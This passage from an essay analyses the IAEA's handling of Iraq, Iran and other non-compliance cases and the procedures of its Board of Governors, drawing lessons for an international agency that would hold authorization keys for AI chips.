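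Iraq then handed over design drawings, samples and minutes of committee meetings. These showed that its engineers had taken the original dimensions from a few imported rockets before 1987, and that successive committees had changed the tolerances whenever the project ran into trouble. The Agency also asked whether Iraq could have built a centrifuge from the tubes, and a team of international centrifuge manufacturing specialists judged it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the redesign. Inspectors also looked for other centrifuge parts. None of the twelve types of magnet Iraq had declared would work directly in a centrifuge bearing. Inspectors had also found papers about purchases of carbon fibre, another rotor material, but its specifications did not suit rotors.

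ElBaradei's conclusion became firmer only as this evidence came in. On 7 March he told the Council that the tubes were "not likely" to have been for centrifuges and that the Agency would continue to investigate.

### The Niger documents

The second claim was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. A British government dossier published it in September 2002. On 27 January 2003 ElBaradei told the Council that the Agency did not have enough information to judge it and asked governments for more. The next evening President Bush repeated the claim in his State of the Union address and attributed it to the British.

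By then the United States had held the key documents for more than three months. An Italian journalist had given copies to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. They appeared to be letters and an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. The Senate Intelligence Committee later established that the United States gave the Agency copies on 4 February, though early press accounts, such as one relayed by Democracy Now!, had named Britain as the source. ElBaradei said only that the documents came from "a number of States".

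The Agency asked both governments for their accounts, and both denied a sale. Iraq suggested that one of its officials might have started the rumour by visiting Niger and other African countries in February 1999. Inspectors then obtained genuine letters from several offices of Niger's government and compared their format, contents and signatures with the suspect papers. Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that one of the forged letters, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. An IAEA official told him that anyone with an internet search engine could have spotted some of the mistakes. Outside experts agreed with the Agency, and on 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were not authentic. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick 2003) reported the finding in *The Washington Post* the next day and quoted an American official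 who admitted, "We fell for it."

The United States held the papers for about seventeen weeks before giving them to the Agency, which exposed the forgery 31 days later. Most of the delay came from the accuser, and a key holder could not shorten that part by hiring better analysts. A treaty could help by entitling the key holder to disregard an accusation until the accuser hands over its evidence.

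### The Iraq Survey Group's verdict

After the invasion, the US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* by Duelfer, the group's last leader. It could enter any building, read captured files and question imprisoned officials. Its agreement with the IAEA carries a good deal of weight because it worked for a government that badly wanted to find weapons.

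*Nuclear*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's final report, concludes that Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and that Iraq made no concerted effort to restart it. It also concludes that the best explanation for the tubes was that they were for making 81 mm rockets. The group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It did find a May 2001 letter in which the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi reported turning down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium, reportedly from the Congo.

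The one remaining defence of the Niger story is a 2004 British review under Lord Butler, which judged the original British claim "well-founded" because it rested on intelligence about the 1999 visit and not on the forged papers. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led the old weapons programme, told the Survey Group that the Iraqi ambassador who made the visit had only carried an invitation to Niger's president. The group warned that Jafar's accounts varied, but it found nothing that contradicted this one. The remaining dispute is about what the ambassador hoped to discuss, and neither account involves a completed purchase.

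The Survey Group's account of the tubes is less tidy than the IAEA's. ElBaradei had described a "coherent picture" of a well-documented rocket design. The Survey Group learned that a committee of seventeen had tightened the tolerances in 2000, partly to look effective, and that several engineers thought many of the changes made no technical sense. They were afraid of the minister in charge, and a manager who bought faulty tubes could be jailed until he repaid their cost. In January 2003 the Iraqi army accepted domestically made tubes with looser tolerances after they flew well enough, while buyers were still negotiating through a Syrian company for tubes that met the tighter ones.

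On 6 March 2003, the day before ElBaradei's last report, Iraq wrote to the IAEA that its old rockets already met the stricter standard. Captured quality-control records show this was untrue. The false claim probably came too late to influence the Agency, which had its own reasons for rejecting the centrifuge theory. If it had influenced the Agency, it would have supported the right conclusion. A government can be innocent of the main charge and still mislead inspectors about the details, usually because officials are protecting themselves. Inspectors of AI laboratories should expect the same from engineers who have exaggerated their results to their own managers.

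The Survey Group also found things that the inspectors had missed. The former head of the centrifuge programme had kept prohibited documents and components, and a scientist from another enrichment project had done something similar. In January 2003 the IAEA had still listed the missing centrifuge papers among its unanswered questions, so it knew about that gap but could not fill it. Duelfer thought that Saddam Hussein probably meant to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, as RFE/RL reported, although his team found no formal written plan. ElBaradei did not address such intentions in his reports, and inspections could hardly have revealed them.

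### How good the evidence was at the time

Critics in Washington said that the IAEA had missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 and might well be missing another. They were right about the earlier failure, but American intelligence had failed too. In November 1990 it judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s, and after the war analysts were shocked to discover how far Iraq had got. According to the WMD Commission, they drew the wrong lesson from this mistake. They came to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and they treated evidence of innocence as a sign of successful concealment. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called it a cover story.

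The Agency's work in Iraq changed after the 1991 war. It spent seven years dismantling Iraq's nuclear programme, and by 2002 it knew the people, the factories and the methods Iraq had tried. That knowledge is a better reason to trust its later findings than any general reputation for competence.

A harder objection is that failing to find something does not prove its absence. How much it lowers the probability depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an observer in November 2002 thought it 70 percent likely that Iraq had restarted its programme. If the programme was a full enrichment plant, and a hundred days of inspections had a 90 percent chance of detecting it, finding nothing would lower that probability to about 19 percent. If the programme was a few scientists testing one centrifuge in a workshop, and the chance of detection was only 20 percent, finding nothing would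 lower it only to 65 percent. ElBaradei's findings were therefore strong evidence against a plant that could make bomb material, but weak evidence against early research.

The conclusions about the tubes and the Niger papers do not have this weakness. In both cases inspectors tested a specific accusation and found positive evidence for another explanation. Together these results removed most of the American case about current nuclear work. Blix's findings on chemical and biological weapons were less conclusive, because Iraq could not account for stocks it had once possessed and such weapons are easier to hide. In January, in *An Update on Inspection* (Blix 2003), he told the Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament.

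The inspectors' access also depended on the threat of war. Iraq had kept them out for nearly four years, and it agreed to readmit them in September 2002, days after President Bush had demanded action at the United Nations. ElBaradei told the Council in March that Iraq's recent helpfulness was "possibly as a result of ever-increasing pressure". Those who favoured war could fairly claim some credit for the inspections. But the threat could not last as long as the inspectors needed. In January ElBaradei asked for "the next few months", while an invasion force was gathering in Kuwait and its commanders did not want to delay into the summer heat. Any system that relies on a threat of force to gain access also has to work to the timetable of whoever makes the threat.

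### The campaign against ElBaradei

On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council and emphasized the tubes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, the IAEA had briefed him on its disagreement. His own department's experts had also objected to his draft. He mentioned that experts disagreed, then dismissed their doubts. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney told NBC, "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong," and said that the Agency had repeatedly underestimated Saddam Hussein. The United States advised the IAEA to remove its staff, and the inspectors left on 18 March. The invasion began two days later.

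The occupying powers did not invite the Agency to resume its search. A small team went back in June 2003 to check the uranium store near Tuwaitha, which looters had entered. In October 2004 ElBaradei wrote to the Council that almost all of the HMX still under IAEA seal before the war, more than 190 tonnes, had disappeared from an unguarded depot. The letter became public about a week before the American presidential election, and Bush's supporters accused ElBaradei of trying to influence the result. Iraq's new government had told him of the loss two weeks earlier and he was obliged to report it, but the timing made him more enemies in Washington.

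That December *The Washington Post* reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepted telephone calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats, and that officials were searching them for material that could help remove him. According to the newspaper's anonymous sources, the calls contained nothing improper, though some people thought they showed him trying to help Iran out of its difficulties. The US government did not confirm the report, but it was plausible because a leaked American memorandum had already revealed a plan to monitor Security Council delegations before the vote on the war. A key holder should assume that the strongest powers will listen to its deliberations and may know how its head intends to decide before the other members do.

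The United States publicly argued that heads of UN organisations should serve no more than two terms, an informal rule that the main contributor countries had often ignored. Its real complaints were about Iraq and, increasingly, about ElBaradei's caution over Iran. American officials hoped that the Australian foreign minister, Alexander Downer, would stand, but he declined, and nobody else came forward. By the spring of 2005 hardly any other government on the Board supported the attempt to replace ElBaradei. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice met him on 9 June, the United States dropped its objection, and the Board reappointed him by consensus on 13 June. He and the Agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

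The campaign against ElBaradei failed largely because the United States could not veto his appointment and found no rival candidate. The Survey Group's findings also helped him, because by then they had shown he was right about Iraq. If he had made an honest mistake, he would probably have lost much of his support, so the head of an agency holding chip keys may not survive a well-founded but wrong decision as easily.

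### The power to close factories

The Agency had some power to stop nuclear work in Iraq. Under the 1991 ceasefire terms it destroyed the weapons complex at Al Atheer in 1992 and closed a uranium mine, and Resolution 1441 renewed its right to shut facilities. It used these powers effectively, against a defeated country and with the Security Council behind it. ElBaradei could tell the Council that the evidence was wrong and ask for more time, but the Agency had no comparable power to stop the United States from going to war.

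His firmness is limited evidence about key holding, because American officials did not need his consent and so had no reason to use all their leverage against him. Most of the known campaign against him came more than a year later and concerned his job. If the invasion had required his signature, they could have threatened the Agency's budget, offered him something, or pressed the governments that appointed him. Nobody knows how he or the Board would have responded.

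ElBaradei's refusal was also the kind that is easiest for an international secretariat to make. Washington wanted him to declare a danger, and he answered that the evidence did not support one. Governments with profitable AI industries would more often press an agency holding the keys to keep authorizing chips. To resist them, the agency would have to declare a danger on incomplete evidence, and ElBaradei's reports on Iraq contain no example of that.

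If the IAEA had been signing weekly authorizations for AI chips, fourteen deadlines would have passed between the inspectors' return and ElBaradei's March 2003 report. Refusing to sign while a serious accusation remained open would have stopped the world's AI hardware all winter because of suspicions about tubes that were actually for rockets. A rule of signing until someone proved a danger would have been right for Iraq in 2003, but the agency would also have kept signing in 1990, during Iraq's crash programme to build a nuclear weapon.

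## How the Board of Governors reaches decisions

In an ordinary safeguards case, the Director General takes a suspected breach to the Board of Governors, where 35 governments decide how to classify it and whether to report it to the Security Council. In Iraq, however, the Agency worked under Security Council resolutions, and Director General ElBaradei reported to the Council directly. An agency holding chip authorization keys would need a body like the Board above its staff.

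### Who sits on the Board

The outgoing Board designates thirteen states each year. Ten are the members most advanced in nuclear technology, including uranium production. The other three are the most advanced members from those of eight world regions that have no state among the ten. Canada, Germany, Japan, India, Australia and the five nuclear-weapon states return every year, and Argentina and Brazil alternate in the Latin American seat. According to Mayhew, the United States was already calling such states "de facto permanent members" by the end of the 1960s. The Board has not always followed technical rank. In 1977 it refused to designate apartheid South Africa and gave the African seat to Egypt, whose nuclear industry was much smaller.

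Of the 22 elected seats, Latin America gets five, Western Europe and Africa get four each, Eastern Europe gets three, the Middle East and South Asia share two, and South East Asia and the Far East get one each. The last two seats rotate among regions in Africa and Asia. A state that has served two years must step down before it can stand again. Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026) lists the eleven that joined in September 2026, among them Angola, Honduras, Kuwait, New Zealand and Sweden.

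The regional groups usually settle among themselves whose turn it is to serve on the Board, and no group has to admit a new member. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent about thirty years trying to join one. In 2025 it announced it would contest the Far East seat the Philippines expected to take, and after hard bargaining the Far East group let it in. Mayhew counts twelve IAEA members that have no group and therefore cannot stand for election.

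The General Conference agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board to 43 seats. The change needs acceptance by two-thirds of all member states, and by 2025, 68 of the necessary 120 had accepted. Only eight of them had done so since 2017, while the number required had risen by 24 since 2007 as new countries joined the Agency. If both trends continue, the amendment will never take effect. It also requires a list assigning every member to a region, and Arab governments objected in 1998 to any solution that put Israel in their region.

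If a chip-key treaty copied this arrangement, it would probably be hard to change later. Reserving seats for the "most advanced" states would put the United States and China on the board permanently, which is probably the least they would accept. Countries that belong to no regional group would have a legitimate grievance, because they would lose their AI hardware in a pause but could never sit on the board that ordered it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates AI governance arrangements partly on whether the people affected can challenge, review and override decisions.

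### Majorities, abstentions and consensus

Each member of the Board has one vote, and none has a veto. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require a two-thirds majority to set the budget, appoint a Director General, change the rules or reopen a decision less than four months old. Nearly everything else, including a finding of non-compliance, needs only a simple majority. Only votes for or against count, a tie defeats the proposal, and at least 24 governors must attend. A state that falls two years behind with its dues normally loses its vote.

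In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with eleven abstentions and one member absent. Only votes for and against count, so the 17 made up 74 percent of the total, enough to meet even a two-thirds requirement. Under a rule requiring a majority of all 35 members, the finding would have fallen one vote short.

For an agency holding the keys, the wording of the motion would matter as much as the majority needed to pass it. If governors voted each week on whether to sign, a 17-17 tie would stop the world's industrial AI hardware. The absence of twelve governors would also stop it, because the remaining 23 would not make a quorum. A government that wanted a pause, or wanted to be paid for not causing one, would need eleven others to stay away with it. If governors voted instead on whether to withhold the signature, a tie or the lack of a quorum would leave the hardware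 running.

The Board usually decides without a vote. The chair either negotiates a text until no governor insists on a vote, or sums up the discussion in a statement that replaces a resolution. Diplomats in Vienna valued this practice because an accused state found it harder to dismiss a decision that nobody had opposed. Consensus has become less common, especially over Iran. In *Is the IAEA Board up to the job*, Rauf (2024) complained of "rampant politicization, factionalism and lack of technical focus". After a resolution on Iran in June 2026, the Iranian mission in Vienna called the vote "shaky", according to NAMPA's *IAEA Board of Governors Adopts Politicized, Unprofessional Resolution* (2026).

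Consensus also takes time. The United States opposed a 44-seat Board in the 1980s partly because it expected a larger Board to have more trouble agreeing. The governors of an agency holding chip authorization keys would have to reach consensus within a week.

### From a breach to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board "shall" report to the Security Council any non-compliance it finds, so its discretion is almost entirely over whether to make that finding. In February 1993 it supported Blix's demand for a special inspection in North Korea but kept the word "non-compliance" out of its resolution, because using it would have forced a report. It used the word five weeks later, after North Korea announced it was leaving the non-proliferation treaty.

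The Statute doesn't define non-compliance. By 2009 the Board had found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya and Iran in non-compliance with their non-proliferation treaty agreements. There was still no established definition of the term, according to Carlson's article *Defining Noncompliance*, published by the Arms Control Association.

Comprehensive safeguards agreements add a second route, under which the Board *may* report a state if the Agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted to weapons. Diversion is narrower than non-compliance. VCDNP (2022), a paper from the Vienna research centre where Mayhew works, describes it as using nuclear material for a purpose the agreement prohibits, which in practice means making nuclear explosives. For example, a scientist who enriches a tiny amount of uranium out of curiosity and tells nobody has broken the agreement without diverting anything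 to a bomb.

The Director General can shift the decision through his choice of words. In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran was "in breach of its obligation to comply", a phrase close to the Statute's term but not identical to it. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department until 2005, argued in the Arms Control Association's *Safeguards Noncompliance* that ElBaradei deliberately left the formal finding to the Board, and that this may have politicised work that should have stayed technical. The opposing view is that governments should make the finding because they have to live with its consequences. Both positions are reasonable, but leaving the finding to governments gives them room to treat similar cases differently.

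### Five cases

Between 1992 and 2011 the Board dealt with five states that had hidden nuclear work of very different sizes.

| Case | What the state had not declared | How it came to light | What the Board did | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | About 0.1 g of separated plutonium | The government that replaced the communist regime invited inspectors | Reported the case to the Security Council for information | None |
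| Libya, 2004 | Imported uranium, centrifuges and small plutonium experiments | Libya admitted it after secret talks with the United States and Britain | Found non-compliance and reported it "for information purposes only" | None; consensus |
| South Korea, 2004 | 0.2 g of enriched uranium, about 0.7 g of plutonium and some 150 kg of uranium metal | The government disclosed the enrichment while preparing its first Additional Protocol declaration | Issued a chair's statement of "serious concern", with no finding and no report | None |
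| Egypt, 2005 | Uranium and thorium, irradiation experiments and parts of its laboratories | Agency staff read papers that Egyptian scientists had published | Discussed the case, with no finding and no report | None |
| Syria, 2011 | A nearly finished reactor | Israel bombed it in 2007 and the United States briefed the Agency in 2008 | Found non-compliance and reported it | 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions |

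Among the states that confessed, Libya had the most advanced weapons program. It had bought centrifuges and drawings of a bomb from the Khan network. The Board found Libya in non-compliance on 10 March 2004, twelve weeks after Libya announced that it would give up the program, and praised its openness in the same resolution. The Security Council welcomed Libya's decision and imposed no sanctions.

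South Korea's lasers had enriched some of the uranium to 77 percent, close to weapons grade. The plutonium dated from 1982. South Korea had also put off the Agency's earlier requests to visit the laser laboratory.

Egypt's experiments ran from 1990 to 2003 and, as far as the Agency could tell, separated no plutonium. The Secretariat called the failures "a matter of concern", a slightly milder phrase than it had used for South Korea.

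Syria was the only one of the five states to deny everything and the only one whose case came to a vote. Russia and China voted against the finding, arguing that a reactor that no longer existed posed no threat. The Security Council discussed the case once and took no action.

### Favouritism, or gravity and cooperation

In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt argued that the Board had been inconsistent, treating differently each of the breaches by Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt that the Secretariat had reported since 2003. He thought the Secretariat should have called the South Korean and Egyptian breaches non-compliance. Goldschmidt (2009) later objected that the Agency's subsequent annual reports had hardly discussed Egypt, which gave the false impression that the matter was resolved. ElBaradei was Egyptian, which made the sparse reporting look worse, although no evidence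 has emerged that his nationality affected it.

Others pointed to alliances. In *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (Carnegie Endowment, 2009), the physicist James Acton observed that the United States had raised few public concerns about South Korea, its ally. Porter went further in *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009), citing a *Washington Post* report that the South Koreans had threatened to undermine ElBaradei's re-election. But Porter also reported that some American officials were willing to send South Korea to the Security Council to create a precedent for Iran.

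Defenders of the Board reply that it weighs how serious a breach is and how well the state cooperates. South Korea and Egypt had worked with small amounts of nuclear material, had stopped, and helped the inspectors once they were caught or had confessed. If the Board had punished South Korea for what it disclosed under the Additional Protocol, defenders argue, other governments would have had a reason to lie in their declarations or to stay out of the Protocol.

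The seriousness of a violation and the state's cooperation explain why the Board reported to the Security Council on Syria, which had built a whole reactor and obstructed the investigation. They also explain why its report on Libya was so gentle. They don't explain why it reported Romania but not South Korea. Both countries had separated less than a gram of plutonium, and both governments volunteered the information and cooperated. South Korea had separated more plutonium than Romania and had also enriched uranium.

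The factor that best fits the Board's decisions is whether the state objected to being reported to the Security Council. Romania's new government was exposing the crimes of a regime it had overthrown, and Libya wanted public credit for changing course, so a report did little harm to either. South Korea's experiments had happened under governments that its leaders could not disown so easily, and Seoul lobbied hard against a report. Syria objected too, but it had few friends among the governments that voted for the finding. Five cases can't establish a pattern, and Egypt's is too obscure to help. Still, a friendly or well-connected state that resists is probably less likely to be reported than the gravity of its violations and its level of cooperation alone would suggest.

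A larger sample of votes might settle the question. Political scientists have studied UN General Assembly votes for decades, but the Board usually meets in private and decides without counting votes. Only one of the five cases produced a divided vote that anyone could analyse.

A poor safeguards record does not keep a state off the Board either. Egypt, South Korea, Libya and Syria all had seats in February 2006, when the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Egypt and South Korea voted for the report, Libya abstained, and Syria, which was secretly building a reactor at the time, voted against. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009), Iran has tried to exploit the inconsistencies between its own case and the others.

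Goldschmidt's remedy was for the Board to call every breach a breach and vary the consequences. Libya's case shows that this can work, since the Board reported Libya and thanked it on the same day. The IAEA can express concern, express serious concern, make a finding for information, or make a finding with a demand attached, but an agency holding chip authorization keys could only issue or withhold a signature. Governors reluctant to hurt a friendly country would have to act on that reluctance earlier, when they decided whether the evidence amounted to a danger.

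Favouritism would matter even more in an agency that judged one country at a time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would certify national rules for the most advanced AI. States without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Every time an ally's paperwork fell short, the agency's governors would have to decide whether to excuse it, as the IAEA Board did with South Korea, and billions of dollars of chips would depend on the decision.

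### India's agreement in 2008

India, which never joined the non-proliferation treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state in 1998. In 2005 the United States offered it civilian nuclear trade, which American law and the exporting countries' rules then prohibited. One condition was that India put its civilian plants under permanent IAEA inspection, which required the Board's approval.

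The Secretariat circulated the draft safeguards agreement with India on 9 July 2008, and the Board approved it by consensus on 1 August. India chose which plants the agreement would cover. It had promised to include 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors, and it remained free to use the rest for any purpose. Pakistan, also a Board member, had warned other members in writing that the deal would feed an arms race, but it did not insist on a vote. Five weeks later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, exempted India from its export ban.

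Critics saw the trade as a reward to India for staying outside the treaty, since other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get the same trade. The Board's part is easier to defend, because the Statute allows the Agency to inspect plants at a state's request, India was breaking no agreement with the Agency, and more reactors came under inspection. The episode is relevant here because it shows how fast the Board can act. When the great powers agreed and the smaller states saw no use in resisting, 35 governments settled a historic exception in just over three weeks. After the American briefing on Syria, the Board took more than three years to reach a finding.

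### Five meetings and fifty-two signatures

The IAEA's Board of Governors holds regular meetings in March, June, and November, and two in September. If a danger appeared at a random moment, the next regular meeting would be about six weeks away on average and fourteen weeks away at most. An agency that signed chip authorizations weekly and followed the same calendar would issue 47 of its 52 yearly signatures in weeks when its governors were not meeting.

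Any Board member, or the Director General, can call a session on 72 hours' notice, and the chair can waive the notice period. In June 2025 the Board met the day after American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants. On the morning of 2 March 2026 it held a special session on new strikes in Iran, before the Director General's statement to its regular meeting (IAEA, 2026). These sessions mainly let governments hear a report and state their positions. To make a decision, members need instructions from their 35 capitals. More frequent meetings would therefore not fix what Carnegie Endowment's *Safeguards non-compliance is an NPT violation* (2009) called the regime's principal weakness, the failure to respond quickly and effectively to violations.

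Two of the Board's ordinary rules would also cause trouble for a key holder. A proposal that fails cannot return for four months unless two-thirds agree, so if a vote to pause failed, the agency could issue about seventeen more signatures before the Board voted on it again. Sponsors would no doubt present new evidence as a new proposal, and the chair would have to rule on whether it was one. The yearly elections are a bigger difficulty. Eleven of the 35 members change every September, so a pause of one to two years would have to survive one or two changes of membership. Governments that wanted their chips authorized again would campaign for those seats.

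That leaves two workable arrangements. The governors can let the Director General decide each week, or they can have the staff sign automatically unless the board votes to stop. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a Director General wrongly refuses in one safe week out of 200 and rightly refuses in half of all dangerous weeks. The board, with staff signing by default, wrongly votes to stop in one safe week out of 10,000 and rightly votes to stop in a tenth of dangerous weeks. The table also assumes that errors are independent and that, with three bodies, a refusal by any one stops the chips. It leaves out technical failures.

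| Who decides | Wrongful stop within a year, one body | Wrongful stop within a year, three bodies | Signatures wrongly given before a stop, one body | Signatures wrongly given before a stop, three bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director General, each week | 23% | 54% | 1 on average | 0.1 on average |
| Staff by default, unless the board votes to stop | 0.5% | 1.5% | 9 on average | 2.7 on average |

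Delegation to the Director General makes a wrongful stop much more likely and a wrongful continuation much shorter. Signing by default does the reverse. Nobody knows the true rates, and the table probably overstates how readily a Director General would refuse to sign. A Director General who halted the world's AI hardware by mistake would be blamed alone, while the board would share the blame for a wrongful signature. ElBaradei's choice of the words "in breach" in 2003 shows how a careful official behaves when a word has large consequences. A Director General who wanted another term, or another job, would have a further reason to sign. Delegation might therefore produce fewer wrongful stops and more wrongful signatures than the table suggests.

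A mixed rule would let the Director General withhold the signature for a short fixed period, after which signing would resume unless the Board voted to continue the pause. The IAEA has one rough precedent. Blix demanded the special inspection in North Korea on his own authority on 9 February 1993, and the Board backed him on 25 February. A two-week limit would have expired two days before the Board acted. The limit would therefore need to be nearer a month, but a month without AI hardware would be a serious harm if the Director General were wrong.

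Goldschmidt came to prefer rules that leave less to case-by-case judgment, and *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea* (Goldschmidt 2011) calls for automatic sanctions on states that do not cooperate. A chip-key treaty could similarly require the staff to stop signing when one of Buterin's triggers occurred. The board would then need a majority to restart the chips, and a deadlock would prolong the pause. This would help prevent chips from being wrongly kept running, as long as somebody was willing to certify that the trigger had occurred. That person would again have to choose between "breach" and "non-compliance," and would have a week to decide.

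## The Iran file, 2002 to 2026

The Iran file came before the Board of Governors in 2003 and is still open. Since 2005 the Board has voted on Iran fourteen times. It has found Iran in non-compliance twice, in 2005 and 2025, and reported it to the Security Council after each finding. Between those findings, a negotiated deal gave inspectors closer access in Iran than they had anywhere else. The United States left that deal in 2018, and the bombing campaigns of 2025 and 2026 ended nearly all inspection. By November 2026 the Agency could no longer say where Iran's most dangerous uranium was.

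### From Natanz to the Security Council

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant near Natanz. ElBaradei visited it the following February and saw more than a hundred assembled centrifuges and underground halls big enough for some 50,000. Building the plant broke no rule, because the 180-day rule that had covered Iraq's second enrichment plant applied to Iran too. But Iran had already broken the rules by importing 1.8 tonnes of uranium from China in 1991 without telling the Agency, and by feeding undeclared uranium into test centrifuges at a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric.

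For months, Iran kept inspectors from taking swabs at the workshop, which it refurbished in the meantime. Inspectors took swabs in August 2003 and still found enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched. Iran said the particles came from second-hand centrifuge parts supplied by the Khan network. In 2005 the Agency obtained similar parts from Pakistan, compared the particles on them with those found in Iran, and reported that the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

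The Secretariat told the Board in June 2003 that Iran had failed to meet its obligations, and described the breaches in detail that November. The Board held back from finding Iran in non-compliance because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it provisionally, without ratifying it. The deal broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant at Isfahan that converts uranium into the gas used in centrifuges. The next month the Board found Iran in non-compliance, mostly on evidence it had held for two years. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol within days.

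The Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, and between December 2006 and June 2010 it passed four sanctions resolutions, all with Russian and Chinese votes. American and European sanctions did more economic damage, and Iran's oil exports fell by about half after the European Union stopped buying in 2012. Iran still expanded its enrichment program, from a single chain of 164 centrifuges running in the spring of 2006 to about 19,000 installed by late 2013. Some of these were in a second plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, which Western leaders exposed in September 2009. The sanctions did not make Iran suspend enrichment, but they probably did bring it to negotiate.

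### What the 2015 deal let inspectors see

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. For ten years or more, Iran would enrich uranium only at Natanz, with 5,060 old-model centrifuges, and to no more than 3.67 percent. It would keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched gas. That much gas contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, so enriching all of it to weapons grade would have produced less than a third of the material for one bomb.

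The deal's monitoring was more inventive than its limits. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, but an ordinary safeguards agreement does not cover uranium mines or centrifuge workshops. The deal let inspectors track uranium ore concentrate from the mills for 25 years and monitor the manufacture of centrifuge rotors for 20, so Iran would have needed hidden sources of both uranium and centrifuges to run a secret plant. Inspectors could enter Natanz daily, and instruments on the pipes continuously measured the enrichment of the gas. Iran also resumed applying the Additional Protocol provisionally.

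The deal limited disputes over access to 24 days. If Iran and the Agency could not agree within 14 days about an undeclared site, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide, by five votes if necessary, and Iran then had three days to comply. Critics objected that Iran could empty a building in 24 days, though it is less clear that it could remove every uranium particle. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could supply the five votes until the United States left the deal. After that, a decision would have needed the vote of Russia, China or Iran as well. The Agency never used the procedure.

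The deal included an unusual procedure, known as snapback, for restoring sanctions. Any party that believed Iran was seriously breaking the deal could notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore not protect Iran with a veto, because a veto could only block a resolution continuing the relief.

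### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. By the Agency's account, Iran kept within the main limits for another year, then began exceeding them step by step in July 2019. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had run the old weapons effort, and Iran's parliament responded with a law that ended the deal's extra monitoring from February 2021. In April 2021, after sabotage at Natanz, Iran began enriching to 60 percent.

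Meanwhile the Agency was trying to explain the uranium particles its inspectors had found at places Iran had never declared, beginning with the Turquzabad warehouse. Iran's answers did not satisfy the Agency. The three European parties drafted a resolution in March 2021 but dropped it to protect talks on reviving the deal.

When the Board passed resolutions, Iran usually retaliated against the inspectors or expanded enrichment. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the Agency's cameras. After the resolution of November 2024 it increased its output of 60 percent uranium, and the stock grew from about 182 kg to about 409 kg in under seven months. A board that knows it will lose cameras if it passes a resolution has a reason to delay. But delay also let the stock grow, and the Board had no response that would both preserve monitoring and prevent that growth.

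### The finding of 12 June 2025 and the attacks

In its November 2024 resolution, the Board had asked for a full account of the undeclared sites. The Secretariat delivered it on 31 May 2025, concluding that three of the sites had belonged to an organised nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material. It reported no credible sign that such a programme was still running. On 12 June the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over these sites since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day.

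Israel began bombing Iran early on 13 June. American aircraft struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. The Agency halted its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi told the Board that a national law cannot create obligations for the Agency and that the safeguards agreement remained in force.

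The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, before the first bomb fell, and the finding concerned old uranium traces. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reverses cause and effect by dating the finding to June 2026 and presenting it as a result of Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites. In its June 2026 resolution, as quoted by A News, the Board regretted Iran's failure "to remedy its non-compliance over the past 12 months". Grossi's report of November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, also dates the finding to 12 June 2025.

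In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By November, according to the IAEA, inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025), Iran's ambassador, said that his government had approved every request concerning an undamaged site. On 20 November the Board adopted another resolution, demanding an account of the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

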